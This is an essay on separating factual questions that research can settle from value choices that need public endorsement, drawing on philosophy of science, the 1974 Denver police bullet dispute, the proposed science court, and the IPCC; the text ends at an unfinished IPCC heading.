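# Separating researchable facts from choices that need public endorsement

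## What it means to separate facts from choices

Separating facts from choices means dividing a public question into parts that research can settle and parts that the people affected have to decide. Hydrologists, for example, know more than other people about how likely a flood is, but not about how many miserable nights in an evacuation shelter are worth enduring to prevent one drowning. Scientific panels, regulators and transplant services have all tried to make this separation, and developers of AI systems now face the same task, since their products often answer both kinds of question in a single reply.

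Suppose heavy rain is forecast for a river town, and the mayor must decide by evening whether to order people in the low streets to leave. Whether they should leave is a mixed question, because the answer depends both on facts and on what people value. The factual inputs, which evidence could settle, include the chance that the river tops its bank, how many people would get hurt if they stayed, and how many would crash their cars or miss a dialysis appointment if they left. The value choices, which evidence cannot settle, include how much a needless night away counts against an injury, and whether a risk to an adult who refuses to go counts as much as a risk to a child. Framing choices determine which options, outcomes and groups the analysis counts at all. Perhaps nobody considered moving only the people on ground floors, or nobody counted the farm downstream that floods if the town opens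 its sluice. Framing choices are the easiest to miss, because the analyst has usually made them before anyone starts to calculate.

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), remarked that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers have since taken this to mean that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. For example, a 30% chance of a flood doesn't settle whether people should leave without a judgment about how bad a flood would be compared with an evacuation. John Stuart Mill applied the point to experts. The philosopher of science Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, quotes his view that a scientific reasoner, merely as such, "is not an adviser for practice" and can only show which means lead to which ends. In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist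 Max Weber made this a professional duty, which he called value-freedom: scholars may tell people how to reach their aims and what they would have to sacrifice, but should not use a professor's authority to tell them which aims to have. Weber still thought values had some place in scholarship, and Alexandrova notes that he stressed how much cultural and moral commitments influence what social scientists choose to study. The value-free ideal, a stricter doctrine that developed later, is that moral and political values should not affect how scientists judge evidence.

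Public endorsement means that the people affected accept a choice through a procedure whose decision-makers they can hold to account. A town council provides such a procedure when it votes on an evacuation rule in open session and its members can lose their seats over the vote. Even a good survey does not, because the pollster picks the questions, respondents may not have heard the opposing arguments, and they have nobody to vote out or appeal to if the rule turns out badly. A survey produces a factual finding about what people say they prefer, which can inform the choice.

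### The formula and its conditions

Decision theory has a standard way to write the division down. The worth of an option *a* is

W(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*), summed over all outcomes *s*

where P(*s* | *a*) is the probability that outcome *s* follows if one takes option *a*, and U(*s*) is how good or bad that outcome is. The best option is the one with the largest sum. Advisers supply the P column and the public supplies the U column.

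*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) calls this rule the Bayes criterion and illustrates it with someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. Suppose the skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and an afternoon's skating is exactly as good as a soaking is bad. Trying the ice then scores 4 for the chance of skating and −1 for the chance of getting wet, a total of 3, against 0 for staying ashore, so the skater should try it. Jeffrey adds that anyone who accepts the rule can attack such a decision only by showing that the degrees of belief or the values are unreasonable. In public life, this helps critics see whom to argue with.

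The split is clean only under three conditions, and each of them fails often.

All the outcomes that matter have to be on the list. If the town's analysis covers deaths and money but leaves out the looting of empty houses, it will treat a resident who fears looters as though she did not care about them. The list is a framing choice, and in practice it tends to fall to whoever builds the model, so the public has to endorse the list as well as the values assigned to the outcomes on it.

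Advisers have to report probabilities rather than verdicts. A hydrologist who announces that the town will be safe tonight has already decided how much risk is acceptable, and the mayor cannot tell whether the hydrologist meant a 1% or a 15% chance of flooding.

The worth of an outcome must not depend on anyone's beliefs about how likely it is. Suppose residents think a drowning is worse if officials expected the flood and kept quiet than if nobody foresaw it. Then nobody can fill in the U column before seeing the P column, and a new forecast changes both. Sometimes this can be fixed by listing "death after an ignored warning" as a separate outcome, though that makes the list longer. A more common problem is that people asked how bad a flood would be give a mild answer because they doubt it will happen, so the formula counts its low probability twice.

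Even with all this in order, somebody has to combine many people's values into one column, and how to combine them is also a value choice.

### The decision threshold

With two options and one uncertain event, the calculation reduces to one comparison. Let *p* be the probability of the flood. Let F be the loss from evacuating needlessly, meaning how much worse off the town is if it evacuates and stays dry than if everyone had stayed home. Let M be the loss from failing to evacuate, meaning how much worse off the town is if people stay and the flood comes than if they had left. M includes only the harm that leaving would have prevented, so it excludes damage to kitchens, which the flood would cause either way.

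Leaving gains M with probability *p* and loses F with probability 1 − *p*. So the town should leave if

*p*M > (1 − *p*)F

and, moving the terms in *p* to one side,

*p* > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. It follows from a rule for choosing between two acts that Jeffrey gives in a footnote. The rule multiplies the difference the choice would make under each hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis, adds the results, and chooses according to the sign of the total. He also points out that only ratios matter, so multiplying both F and M by ten leaves the threshold unchanged. People therefore only have to state the weight, which is how many times worse one mistake is than the other, and nobody has to put a price on a life.

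Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance of flooding. If a missed flood is 4 times as bad as a needless evacuation, the threshold for evacuating is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and people leave. If it is twice as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), about 33%, and they stay. Two sides can accept the same forecast and do the arithmetic correctly, yet reach opposite decisions because they weigh the two errors differently. New rain gauges would not change those weights, but they might still end the disagreement over evacuating, because both sides would leave if the new data raised the forecast to 40%.

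At a 30% chance of flooding, the decision changes when M is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times F. The council then only has to decide whether a missed flood is more or less than about 2.3 times as bad as a wasted evacuation. The same method works when the forecast is uncertain. If the hydrologist will commit only to a range of 25% to 35%, the threshold is between about 1.9 and 3. Someone who thinks a missed flood is 4 times as bad should leave at any probability in that range, and someone who thinks it is 1.5 times as bad should stay. Only people whose ratio falls between 1.9 and 3 need a better forecast.

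Established institutions have thresholds of this kind, though they seldom write them as numbers. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* contrasts emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. If sending a heart-attack patient home is, say, 99 times as bad as an unnecessary test, doctors should test when the chance of a heart attack is at least 1%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, about 91%.

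### Whether advisers can stop at probabilities

All of this assumes that advisers can report a probability and stop there. The philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot keep value judgments out of their work. He reasoned that scientific work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and since evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious, morally, a mistake would be. On his view, we should want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner set aside the more usual arguments, which are that having a science at all reflects a value, that scientists choose problems they care about, and that scientists have biases. A defender of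 value-freedom can grant all three and reply that these values enter before the scientific work starts, or against its rules.

Philosophers now call this inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. How serious either error is depends on values. In terms of the threshold, a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has chosen an F and an M, perhaps without noticing. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had consciously put the problem in that form. Douglas reports that the physicist Hans Bethe did calculate the chance of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere, and found it infinitesimally small. Deciding that it was small enough to go ahead was a further judgment, though an easy one in this case.

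Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis depends on values, but he drew the opposite conclusion from this. Consider the hypothesis that a certain lot of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the injection. If the scientist accepts it, the physician gets bad guidance, and if the scientist rejects it, the veterinarian does. A standard set for the most demanding use would be too strict for every other use. Jeffrey therefore argued that the scientist should neither accept nor reject the hypothesis, but give the physician and the veterinarian the same probability and let each apply the values relevant to their case. This is the best argument for the division of labour in the formula, because it shows that one set of probabilities can serve people who want very different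 things.

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists only assign probabilities to hypotheses. He wrote that to determine that the probability is *p* is just to accept the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. His answer is consistent, but it leaves rather unclear what a forecaster is doing when she writes down "30%". Jeffrey ranked this objection among the most serious against his view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his view looks nothing like science as we know it, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation. But he maintained that these problems could not rescue the claim that scientists accept hypotheses.

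Douglas argues that value judgments can enter research before scientists draw their conclusions. In a 1978 study that regulators relied on, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, for two years, then killed them and prepared slides of their livers. Pathologists judged whether each slide showed a tumour. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-read the same slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Erring towards calling doubtful slides cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and invites needless regulation, while erring towards calling them healthy makes it look milder and invites too little. A re-reading sponsored by industry contributed to weaker water-quality standards in Maine. The pathologists gave no verdict on policy, but any value judgments they made in classifying the slides became part of the raw data.

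Scientists can sometimes measure the uncertainty at each step and carry it through to the final figure. But Douglas describes studies that take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for rare cancers such as soft-tissue sarcoma, and how unreliable they are is not well known. Any estimate of the error may also be wrong, so someone must judge whether it is good enough. Douglas considers handing such judgments to outside overseers but rejects the idea, because they would have to follow the research at every stage, with the power to change it, and often only the researchers can see where a mistake might lie.

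The regress that Rudner and Douglas describe is real, but its practical effect varies greatly. A forecaster who raises 30% to 33% out of caution changes the right decision only for people whose thresholds for acting fall between those two numbers. With the rat livers, caution or the lack of it could change how dangerous the chemical appeared, and nobody who read only the final rate could undo the effect. This is a hidden value choice, meaning one made within the factual work and not reported as a choice. Publishing the tumour counts under both a strict and a lenient reading would at least make the choice visible. Philosophers still dispute whether findings hedged in this way are free of values, often citing the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, as an example.

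### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Even advisers who report only probabilities must say what they are probabilities of, and many of the words available for this already contain judgments. The judgment in "safe" is fairly easy to separate out. An engineer who calls an embankment safe is both stating a risk and approving of it, but she can usually report that the chance of a breach is one in two hundred a year and let the council decide whether that is acceptable. "Harm" is more difficult, because nobody can count harms without some view of what is bad for people. Advisers must decide, for example, whether to count a missed week of school, a bad fright, or a frank warning that leaves an old man sleepless.

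Philosophers call such words thick ethical concepts, and the best-known argument about them is in Putnam's *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004). His example is "cruel". A parent who says that a child's teacher is very cruel is criticising him as a teacher and as a man. A historian who writes that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions is using the word with the same meaning, but to describe and explain.

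Defenders of a sharp division have two main replies. The first is that a word like "cruel" is purely factual and the disapproval is an extra. R. M. Hare took this line on "rude", citing a schoolboy who hit a classmate for spitting at him and then cheerfully granted that it had been rude. Putnam answers that the boy could well have meant that rudeness is sometimes justified. This is worth saying only because "rude" is a criticism, whereas nobody bothers to say that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant. The second reply is that analysis can separate the word into a neutral description and an attitude. Putnam asks what the neutral description of "cruel" would be. It cannot be "causing deep suffering", because surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain and were not normally cruel, while someone who corrupts a gifted young person to waste the gift may be extremely cruel and cause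 no obvious pain. On his account, one cannot say which acts "cruel" covers without using that word or a synonym, and applying it to new cases requires being able to see things, at least in imagination, from the point of view of people who care about cruelty.

A precise definition can make a claim checkable without removing the values behind it. Dupré, in *Fact and Value*, imagines psychologists who define a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour. We can then check "Sam is a violent child" by counting. But the definition has a point only because people care about violence, and they would drop it if the count did not track what they care about. Dupré grants that plenty of science does not depend on values in this way. He thinks the charge of the electron is a value-free matter because it has no bearing on anything we care about apart from knowledge itself.

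Putnam's argument seems right, and it rules out any general recipe for splitting evaluative words into two parts, but someone may still be able to split a particular question for a particular purpose. The hydrologist can avoid the word "harm" by reporting the likely depth of water street by street and the number of people expected to need hospital treatment, and leave the council to judge how bad that is. Whoever picks hospital visits to stand in for harm has still left out the sleepless old man. The value choice has moved into what gets measured, where the public can at least see it if the adviser points it out. In *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction*, Putnam doubts that real disputes ever divide so cleanly into facts and values. Philosophers like to imagine two people who agree on the facts and differ only on values, and he asks when a Nazi and an anti-Nazi, or even a Republican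 and a Democrat, ever agreed on the facts. This is hard to deny as an observation about politics, but it is also a reason to have someone try to establish the facts separately.

Alexandrova defines a mixed claim as an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. Mixed claims are research findings, unlike mixed questions, which are about what to do. One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". Psychologists variously define well-being as a good balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotion, satisfaction with one's life, or flourishing, and the choice can reverse the answer. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton titled a 2010 paper "High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being". Whether economic growth is good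 for people therefore depends on which measure the researcher picked. This problem is separate from inductive risk, because a mixed claim would remain value-laden even if the evidence for it were perfect.

One remedy, which Alexandrova traces to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, is to put the definition into an if-clause, as in "if well-being is life satisfaction, then higher income raises it". She thinks this only moves the problem, because someone must still choose which definitions to study, and there are too many to study them all. Researchers face similar choices throughout their work, such as what counts as healthy parental involvement. She also argues that researchers learn something about values from their facts, and that a strict division of labour would waste this knowledge. For example, psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what institutions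 did to orphans.

In *Values in science*, Peters (2020) defends the if-clause, arguing that it keeps the definition visible and stops economists from passing off one notion of well-being as the correct one. He answers the worry about wasted knowledge by saying that those who decide about values would be doing their job badly if they ignored what researchers had learned. Peters has the stronger argument on these points, and the formula requires advisers to include the if-clause. In a footnote, however, he concedes that if a small scientific elite studied well-being only under some obscure theory, its results could be perfectly objective and people would still have good moral grounds for complaint. Careful wording can make clear which definition a finding uses, but it cannot give the people whose lives the finding concerns any part in choosing that definition.

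Alexandrova proposes that researchers state their value assumptions and check whether a finding holds under all the rival definitions. Where it does not, they should put the choice to a deliberation that includes the people affected. Her example is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which consulted the public between 2010 and 2012 on how to measure national well-being. It published its proposed measures and asked whether they gave a complete picture and balanced objective and subjective indicators correctly, so respondents could object to the framing as well as the details. The resulting measure includes life satisfaction and a sense of meaning alongside life expectancy and educational achievement. The consultation went well beyond a survey but fell somewhat short of public endorsement, because the respondents were whoever chose to answer an online questionnaire. Alexandrova would prefer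 a representative sample of those affected to deliberate with the researchers, scholars of rival approaches and the officials who will use the results. She admits that such exercises are expensive and may come to nothing.

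## Two American attempts of the 1970s: police bullets in Denver and the science court

In the 1970s, two groups of American researchers tried to use procedures to separate facts from values in disputes where the opponents already distrusted one another. Each procedure had experts judge only the factual questions and left the value judgments to other people. The first settled which bullets the Denver police would carry. The second, the science court, never held the full trial its promoters wanted, though they tested several of its parts.

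### Police bullets in Denver

In 1974 the Denver Police Department decided to change its handgun ammunition. It complained mainly that the conventional round-nosed bullet had too little "stopping effectiveness", meaning that a person shot by an officer might still be able to shoot back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. Its supporters said that it would stop people better and also penetrate and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets under another name and caused far worse injuries. A proposed city law, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them. The city held its usual public hearings, and both sides looked for ballistics experts to support them.

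Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist, and his colleague Leonard Adelman worked on this dispute and described the result in the journal *Science* in 1976. Hammond studied how people turn many pieces of information into one judgment. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, credit him with pioneering a way of analysing this, the lens model, which he took from his teacher Egon Brunswik. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) retold the Denver case in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, an article on simple scoring formulas. He thought the trouble was that everyone argued for or against particular bullets. In his account, council members who backed a bullet were making claims about wounds, and ballistics experts who backed one were making claims about how much injury the city should accept, so each group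 was doing the other's job badly.

Hammond and Adelman first asked the policymakers what a bullet ought to do and ought to avoid. Three properties came out of this:

- stopping effectiveness, defined as the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire
- the probability of serious injury
- the probability of harm to bystanders

They then had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each property, without asking them which bullet the police should buy. Finally, they weighted the three ratings and added them up to give each bullet a single score.

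The experts' ratings showed that serious injury and harm to bystanders went together almost perfectly, because both depend largely on how far a bullet penetrates. Stopping effectiveness depends largely on the width of the entry wound, so a bullet that makes a wide, shallow wound can do well on all three measures. Both sides had instead argued as if bullets lay on one line, from feeble and fairly harmless to effective and deadly. Only eight bullets lay on the trade-off curve, the set of best achievable combinations of stopping effectiveness and harm, where more stopping means more harm. Every other bullet was worse than one of these eight on stopping or on harm and no better on the other. The ratings were enough to discard all of those, given only that people prefer more stopping and less harm, which nobody in Denver disputed.

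The city needed weights for the three properties to choose among the eight bullets, but the policymakers could not agree on any. Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting the properties equally. The top-scoring bullet had more stopping effectiveness than the one the police were then using, and was less likely to cause serious injury or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to injure than the bullet the police department had recommended. Hammond and Adelman reported that the city council "and all other parties concerned" accepted it, and that the police were using it by the time the paper was written.

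The Denver procedure failed to get agreement only on the weights, though people often remember it as a case in which researchers drew out the public's weights. This table illustrates how much the researchers' substitute for agreed weights could matter. The ratings are invented, on a scale where 100 is best, and follow the pattern that Dawes reports.

| Bullet | Stopping effectiveness | Low risk of serious injury | Low risk to bystanders | Score, three equal weights | Score, half for stopping and a quarter for each of the others |
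|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old round-nosed bullet | 30 | 45 | 45 | 40.0 | 37.5 |
| Bullet the police wanted | 85 | 35 | 35 | 51.7 | 60.0 |
| Compromise bullet | 55 | 60 | 60 | 58.3 | 57.5 |

The compromise beats the old bullet under any weights because it scores better on all three properties. It also beats the bullet the police wanted if the three properties get equal weight, but with these numbers it loses once stopping effectiveness gets more than about 45% of the total. Because two of the three properties rose and fell together, equal weights gave about two-thirds of the total to avoiding deep penetration and one-third to stopping an attacker. That may well be a good answer, since a person shot by the police and a passer-by are different people, and someone can reasonably want to count them separately. But the number of headings on the list settled part of the weighting before anyone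 chose a weight. Someone else could put both people under a single heading of harm, give harm and stopping half the weight each, and end up with a different bullet.

Dawes argues that, in general, weights matter less than people think. The task in his field is usually prediction, such as predicting how faculty will later rate a graduate student. A score that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated at .48 with the later ratings, compared with .19 for the admissions committee's judgments. He concludes that people are good at knowing which variables to look at but bad at combining them. If two variables are uncorrelated, a score that counts the first double and a score that counts the second double still correlate at .80, so getting the weights somewhat wrong does little damage.

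The second half of this argument gives little support to the Denver weights. Dawes notes that the result holds as long as the variables are not negatively correlated. They always are on a trade-off curve, because a bullet that gains on one goal loses on the other. With a perfect negative correlation, doubling one weight instead of the other would reverse the ranking. Faculty ratings also eventually show whether the formula worked, whereas no later observation could show that Denver should have given stopping effectiveness 40% instead of a third. The first half of the argument does apply to Denver. Finding the right properties and having competent people rate them removed most of the candidates and produced a bullet that improved on the old one for everybody.

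Federal tests of the same period show that the ratings themselves were less free of values than the division suggests. In *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, Dobbyn, Bruchey and Shubin (1975) wanted to replace opinion with "solid fact". They fired every significantly different bullet then on sale to police, from 9 mm to .45 calibre, into gelatin and measured the temporary cavity each one made. The police turned out to be right about their old ammunition. Among seven types of .38 Special bullet, hollow-points ranked highest for stopping power and the lead round-nose ranked second from last. One reason is that a hollow-point starts to deform at about 215 metres per second, while a round-nosed lead bullet does not until about 340.

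To turn cavities into stopping power, however, the programme had to define what counts as stopping someone. It asked medical experts to imagine an armed criminal who is convinced that only continued aggression will save his life, and to judge which parts of the body, if wounded, would end the attack instantly, leaving aside the effects of pain. It put these judgments into a computer model of the human body, together with data on where officers' shots tend to land. The report defends this scenario, which describes the most determined attacker an officer could meet, as necessarily stringent. If the programme had assumed that most people stop once they are hit, the differences between bullets would probably have looked smaller and the case for changing bullets weaker. The programme also studied ricochet and the penetration of materials, which affect bystanders, but it did not set out to measure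 injury to the person shot. Denver's policymakers put that injury on their list. Whether to include it has a large effect on how hollow-points look, and an advantage of Denver's procedure was that people who answered to voters made that choice.

The council's acceptance came close to public endorsement, since its members were elected, they had held hearings, and the opponents went along. But the parties endorsed a particular bullet that they could look at, which is easier than agreeing in advance to accept whatever a formula produces. The procedure also assumed that the question was which bullet to buy. The federal tests found that the same bullet stops people better when a more accurate officer fires it, so marksmanship training was another way to increase stopping effectiveness, without making any wound worse.

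### The science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, founder and head of the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, had been thinking about disputes in which the experts themselves were the problem. He took a proposal to Congress and then published it in *Science* in 1967. The sociologist Allan Mazur independently reached nearly the same idea after comparing the controversies over nuclear power and fluoridated water. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls that in both cases the experts talked past each other and used rhetorical devices that made their claims harder to examine. In the mid-1970s, newspapers were printing rival advertisements in which hundreds of scientists declared themselves for or against nuclear power, and readers had no way to tell who was right.

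In the procedure that emerged, scientists who disagree in public act as advocates. A referee collects factual statements from each side and identifies those both accept. The advocates then argue over the rest, questioning each other before a panel of scientist-judges who neither specialise in the disputed subject nor have a stake in it. The judges rule only on facts. They might say whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers in a population, but not whether the electricity is worth the cancers, a question on which Mazur wrote that scientists have "no special wisdom or moral prerogative". If the evidence is inconclusive, the judges report this, and policymakers have to act without a firm answer.

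Kantrowitz was well connected, and he persuaded the Ford administration to set up a task force, which published its plan in *Science* and called a meeting at Leesburg, Virginia, in 1976. About 250 people came, including the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the idea's best-known critic, who eventually endorsed a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of the major scientific societies had endorsed one too. Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford within days, and the plan faded because the new administration had other priorities. Mazur thinks the name hurt the plan from the start. Kantrowitz preferred "Institution for Scientific Judgment", but a journalist coined "science court", and critics were soon writing about a supreme court of science that would rule on what was true.

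Kantrowitz (1995) was still defending the idea in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, almost thirty years after he first published it. By then he had reduced it to a single norm, that any scientist who addresses the public or officials on a policy matter should be ready to answer questions in public, including from expert adversaries. His main argument is that if the people who decide policy also control the statement of the facts, they will be tempted to shade the facts until the policy seems to follow from values their audience already holds. The audience then never finds out that its rulers want something different. This is a good reason to attempt a separation even if nobody can complete it. Kantrowitz claims only that people can separate facts from values better if they try, and he grants that the decision to try is itself a value judgment.

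Kantrowitz deals less well with an objection from Al Gore, then vice-president. Gore's 1993 report on reforming the federal government dismissed the science court partly because defining the problem is often subjective and full of political considerations. Even if a court rules impartially on whether a power line's fields cause cancer, somebody has chosen to ask about cancer and not about farmland. Kantrowitz answers that Gore does not want to separate facts from values, which addresses Gore's motives and not his objection. Kantrowitz's own short essay also shows how hard that separation is to maintain. While arguing for it, he blames pessimism about technology on people who want power and presents science-based technology as a grand optimistic strategy.

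### Mazur's trial of the referee

The design depended on the referee getting hostile experts to put their disagreement into statements that evidence could confirm or refute, which he could not force them to do. Mazur, acting as referee, tested whether this was possible in a dispute over high-voltage transmission lines in upstate New York. He described the test in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, written with Andrew Marino and Robert Becker of the Veterans Administration Hospital in Syracuse. Marino and Becker were the leading technical critics of the lines, so the account comes from the referee and one of the two sides. Mazur says that he acted independently during the exercise and that the three decided only afterwards to publish together.

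Mazur wrote to Marino and Becker and to four experts who had argued that the lines' electromagnetic fields were not hazardous. He introduced himself as nonpartisan and asked everyone to help draw up a list of disputed facts. Only Marino and Becker produced one. It made three claims:

1. Fields of this type can cause biological effects in people.
2. The fields of high-voltage lines are likely to do so.
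3. Nobody can show that any such likely effect is harmless.

Most of the pro-line experts rightly called this vague and untestable. "Biological effects" covers almost anything a body does, and to refute the claim that fields can have effects, one would have to show that they cannot, in any respect, for anybody. "Likely" has no number attached. To refute the third claim, an opponent would have to prove that no hazard exists. Mazur gives the example of an imaginary campaigner who says that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. Judges could never reject this, since they would need evidence on every conceivable illness, and their careful report might leave people worried about apple juice for no reason. He found the same device in a real proposal, in which a scientist who opposed supersonic aircraft claimed that they would reduce stratospheric ozone by "up to 20 percent", which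 even a tiny reduction would make true.

The third claim also contained a value choice. It put the burden of proof on whoever said a likely effect was harmless, and who should carry that burden depends on how bad it would be to build a dangerous line compared with abandoning a safe one. Marino and Becker were entitled to a view on this, as were the farmers, but such views do not belong on a list of facts.

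Mazur passed the criticisms on, and Marino and Becker rewrote the list. The new version said that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line of a specified design would be more likely than an unexposed control group to show differences in growth, biological stress, the working of the nervous and cardiovascular systems, and behaviour. It named measures for each, such as height and weight for growth; blood pressure, white blood cells called lymphocytes, and stress-related disease for stress; electrical recordings of the brain and heart for the nervous and cardiovascular systems; and reaction time and short-term memory for behaviour. It no longer used the word "hazardous". Someone could now test the claim by comparing two groups of people, and whether a slightly slower reaction time is a harm worth preventing became a separate question.

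One of the four pro-line experts wrote that the list was still "almost impossible to judge". He pointed out that the indicators were only examples, so if a study found no difference in any of them, the critics could always propose others. He wanted a complete list, with a stated field strength and exposure period. Two others found the statements specific enough to say that they disagreed with them, and the fourth did not comment. In 1993 Mazur recalled general agreement that the revision was much improved. This slightly overstates the experts' approval, though each round did make the claims easier to test.

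The correspondence also cleared up a misunderstanding. The two sides had fought from 1974 to 1977 with almost no direct contact. Marino and Becker believed that one of the pro-line experts thought low-intensity fields could not produce any biological effects, and their first claim attacked that position. When asked, the expert told Mazur that he held no such view, which removed one point of dispute.

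After that the process stopped. The pro-line experts refused to take part in a science court. One called the adversary approach "anti-science", and another said that a hearing might lend Marino's arguments a credibility they did not deserve. A third worried that an untested court might contradict the National Academy of Sciences and affect the nation's system for transporting electricity. Some of these are fair objections to a new procedure, but the last worry is about the consequences of a finding rather than its truth. An expert who won't debate the facts because the answer might hold up power lines is using policy concerns to decide what gets examined. Mazur later saw the same pattern in every trial of the method that he knew of, including Kantrowitz's trials on the leaked chemicals at Love Canal, New York, and on missile defence. The side that was losing the policy fight wanted to take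 part, while the winning side had to be prodded.

Minnesota also had a power-line dispute, a much rougher one, with property damage and violence between protesters and the guardsmen protecting the construction sites. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on the line, but the farmers and the power companies never agreed on terms, and it was never held. The objections that Mazur lists from the New York and Minnesota disputes suggest why the two sides struggled to agree. Besides worrying about their health, opponents objected to the use of eminent domain, which let utilities force farmers to sell a strip of their land. They also thought that the lines would bring nuclear power plants, that the utilities did not serve the public, and that certain elected officials had failed in their duties. A court confined to the effects of electromagnetic fields could have ruled for the companies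 on that question without hearing the farmers' other objections.

### Why one dispute closed and the others did not

Denver succeeded partly because of the kind of question it faced. The city could choose among many bullets, and one turned out to be better than the old one on every property anyone had named. A farmer whose field lies under a proposed line has no comparable option unless the company moves the line onto someone else's field. Both sides in Denver also had a reason to settle, since the police faced a proposed ban and their opponents faced a chief who had already picked his ammunition. The experts on the pro-line side, by contrast, thought a debate could only hurt them. Finally, the Denver procedure began with what policymakers wanted and only then turned to the experts. The science court started from the factual disagreement and gave farmers no opportunity to say that they cared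 more about their land than about the line's possible effects on their health.

The two procedures also asked experts for different things. Denver's experts supplied ratings, including probabilities of injury, which a council member could weigh as she liked. The science court's judges would have ruled on whether claims were true, which would have exposed them to inductive risk. Mazur came to think the judges were unnecessary, though for a different reason. When adversaries worked through their claims, they found they disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected, and existing data could not settle the few disputes that remained. Judges would only have reported that nobody knew. He would have kept the referee and published one list of agreed facts and one of disputed facts. That seems right, and dropping the judges also removes most of the inductive risk.

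Philosophers had objected that facts and values are too entangled to separate, and Mazur answered that total separation is unnecessary. It is enough to remove what he called blatant evaluative or normative statements. Values that all the contending groups share can stay in, and so can values "too subtle to affect practical decisions". By 1993 he was calling the philosophers' objection a red herring. He said that in practice it had always been possible to ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal made people ill without asking what to do about it.

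The Denver ratings support Mazur on shared values. Everyone agreed that a bullet should stop attackers and should not hit bystanders. Those values shaped the whole factual inquiry, but removing them would have helped nobody. The word "contending" in Mazur's rule is a problem, because the groups that take part in a dispute can share an assumption that other people affected by the decision would reject. The rule gives those people no protection.

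The exception for subtle values does worse. According to Mazur, a comparison would adequately refute Marino and Becker's revised list if it showed that exposed and unexposed people differ no more than chance would predict at conventional levels of statistical significance. Suppose that over five years an illness strikes 10 people in every 1,000, and that living near the line raises this to 15. A study of 1,000 exposed and 1,000 unexposed people would reach the conventional 5% level only about one time in six. Otherwise it would find no significant difference, and the companies could claim to have refuted a real 50% increase. The convention can also produce false positives. The revised list names 18 indicators. If the line had no effect and the indicators varied independently, the chance that at least one would cross the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%, and the critics could present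 that one as proof.

Whether to worry more about missing an illness or raising a false alarm is a value choice, though not a blatant one. Marino and Becker made that choice openly in their third claim, while the revised list left it to the convention for statistical significance. Experts on both sides share the convention because they learned it in the same courses, but a farmer and a power company would weigh the two errors differently. Mazur partly recognized this. He points out that a study of radiation and colon cancer with a p-value of .06 would formally count against a link that it strongly suggests, and he recommends that the parties agree on significance levels beforehand. Reporting the estimated increase with its margin of error would be more useful, since readers could then apply their own thresholds.

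A value matters if changing it would change the decision for some of the people affected, whether or not it is blatant. Trying the change shows whether it does. In Denver that would have meant scoring the eight bullets again with stopping effectiveness weighted at a half instead of a third. In New York it would have meant asking how large a study had to be before a finding of no difference counted as evidence. A referee could put such questions to each side by letter, much as Mazur did with his lists, though he wrote to six scientists and none of the farmers.

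## The IPCC: relevant to policy without prescribing it

The science court never became an institution. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988, has attempted a similar division of labour on a far larger scale. It describes its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". The panel aims to tell decision-makers what would follow from each option without telling them which to choose. For example, it may report how far a carbon tax of a given size would cut emissions, but not whether a country should adopt one.

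### Who writes the reports and who approves them

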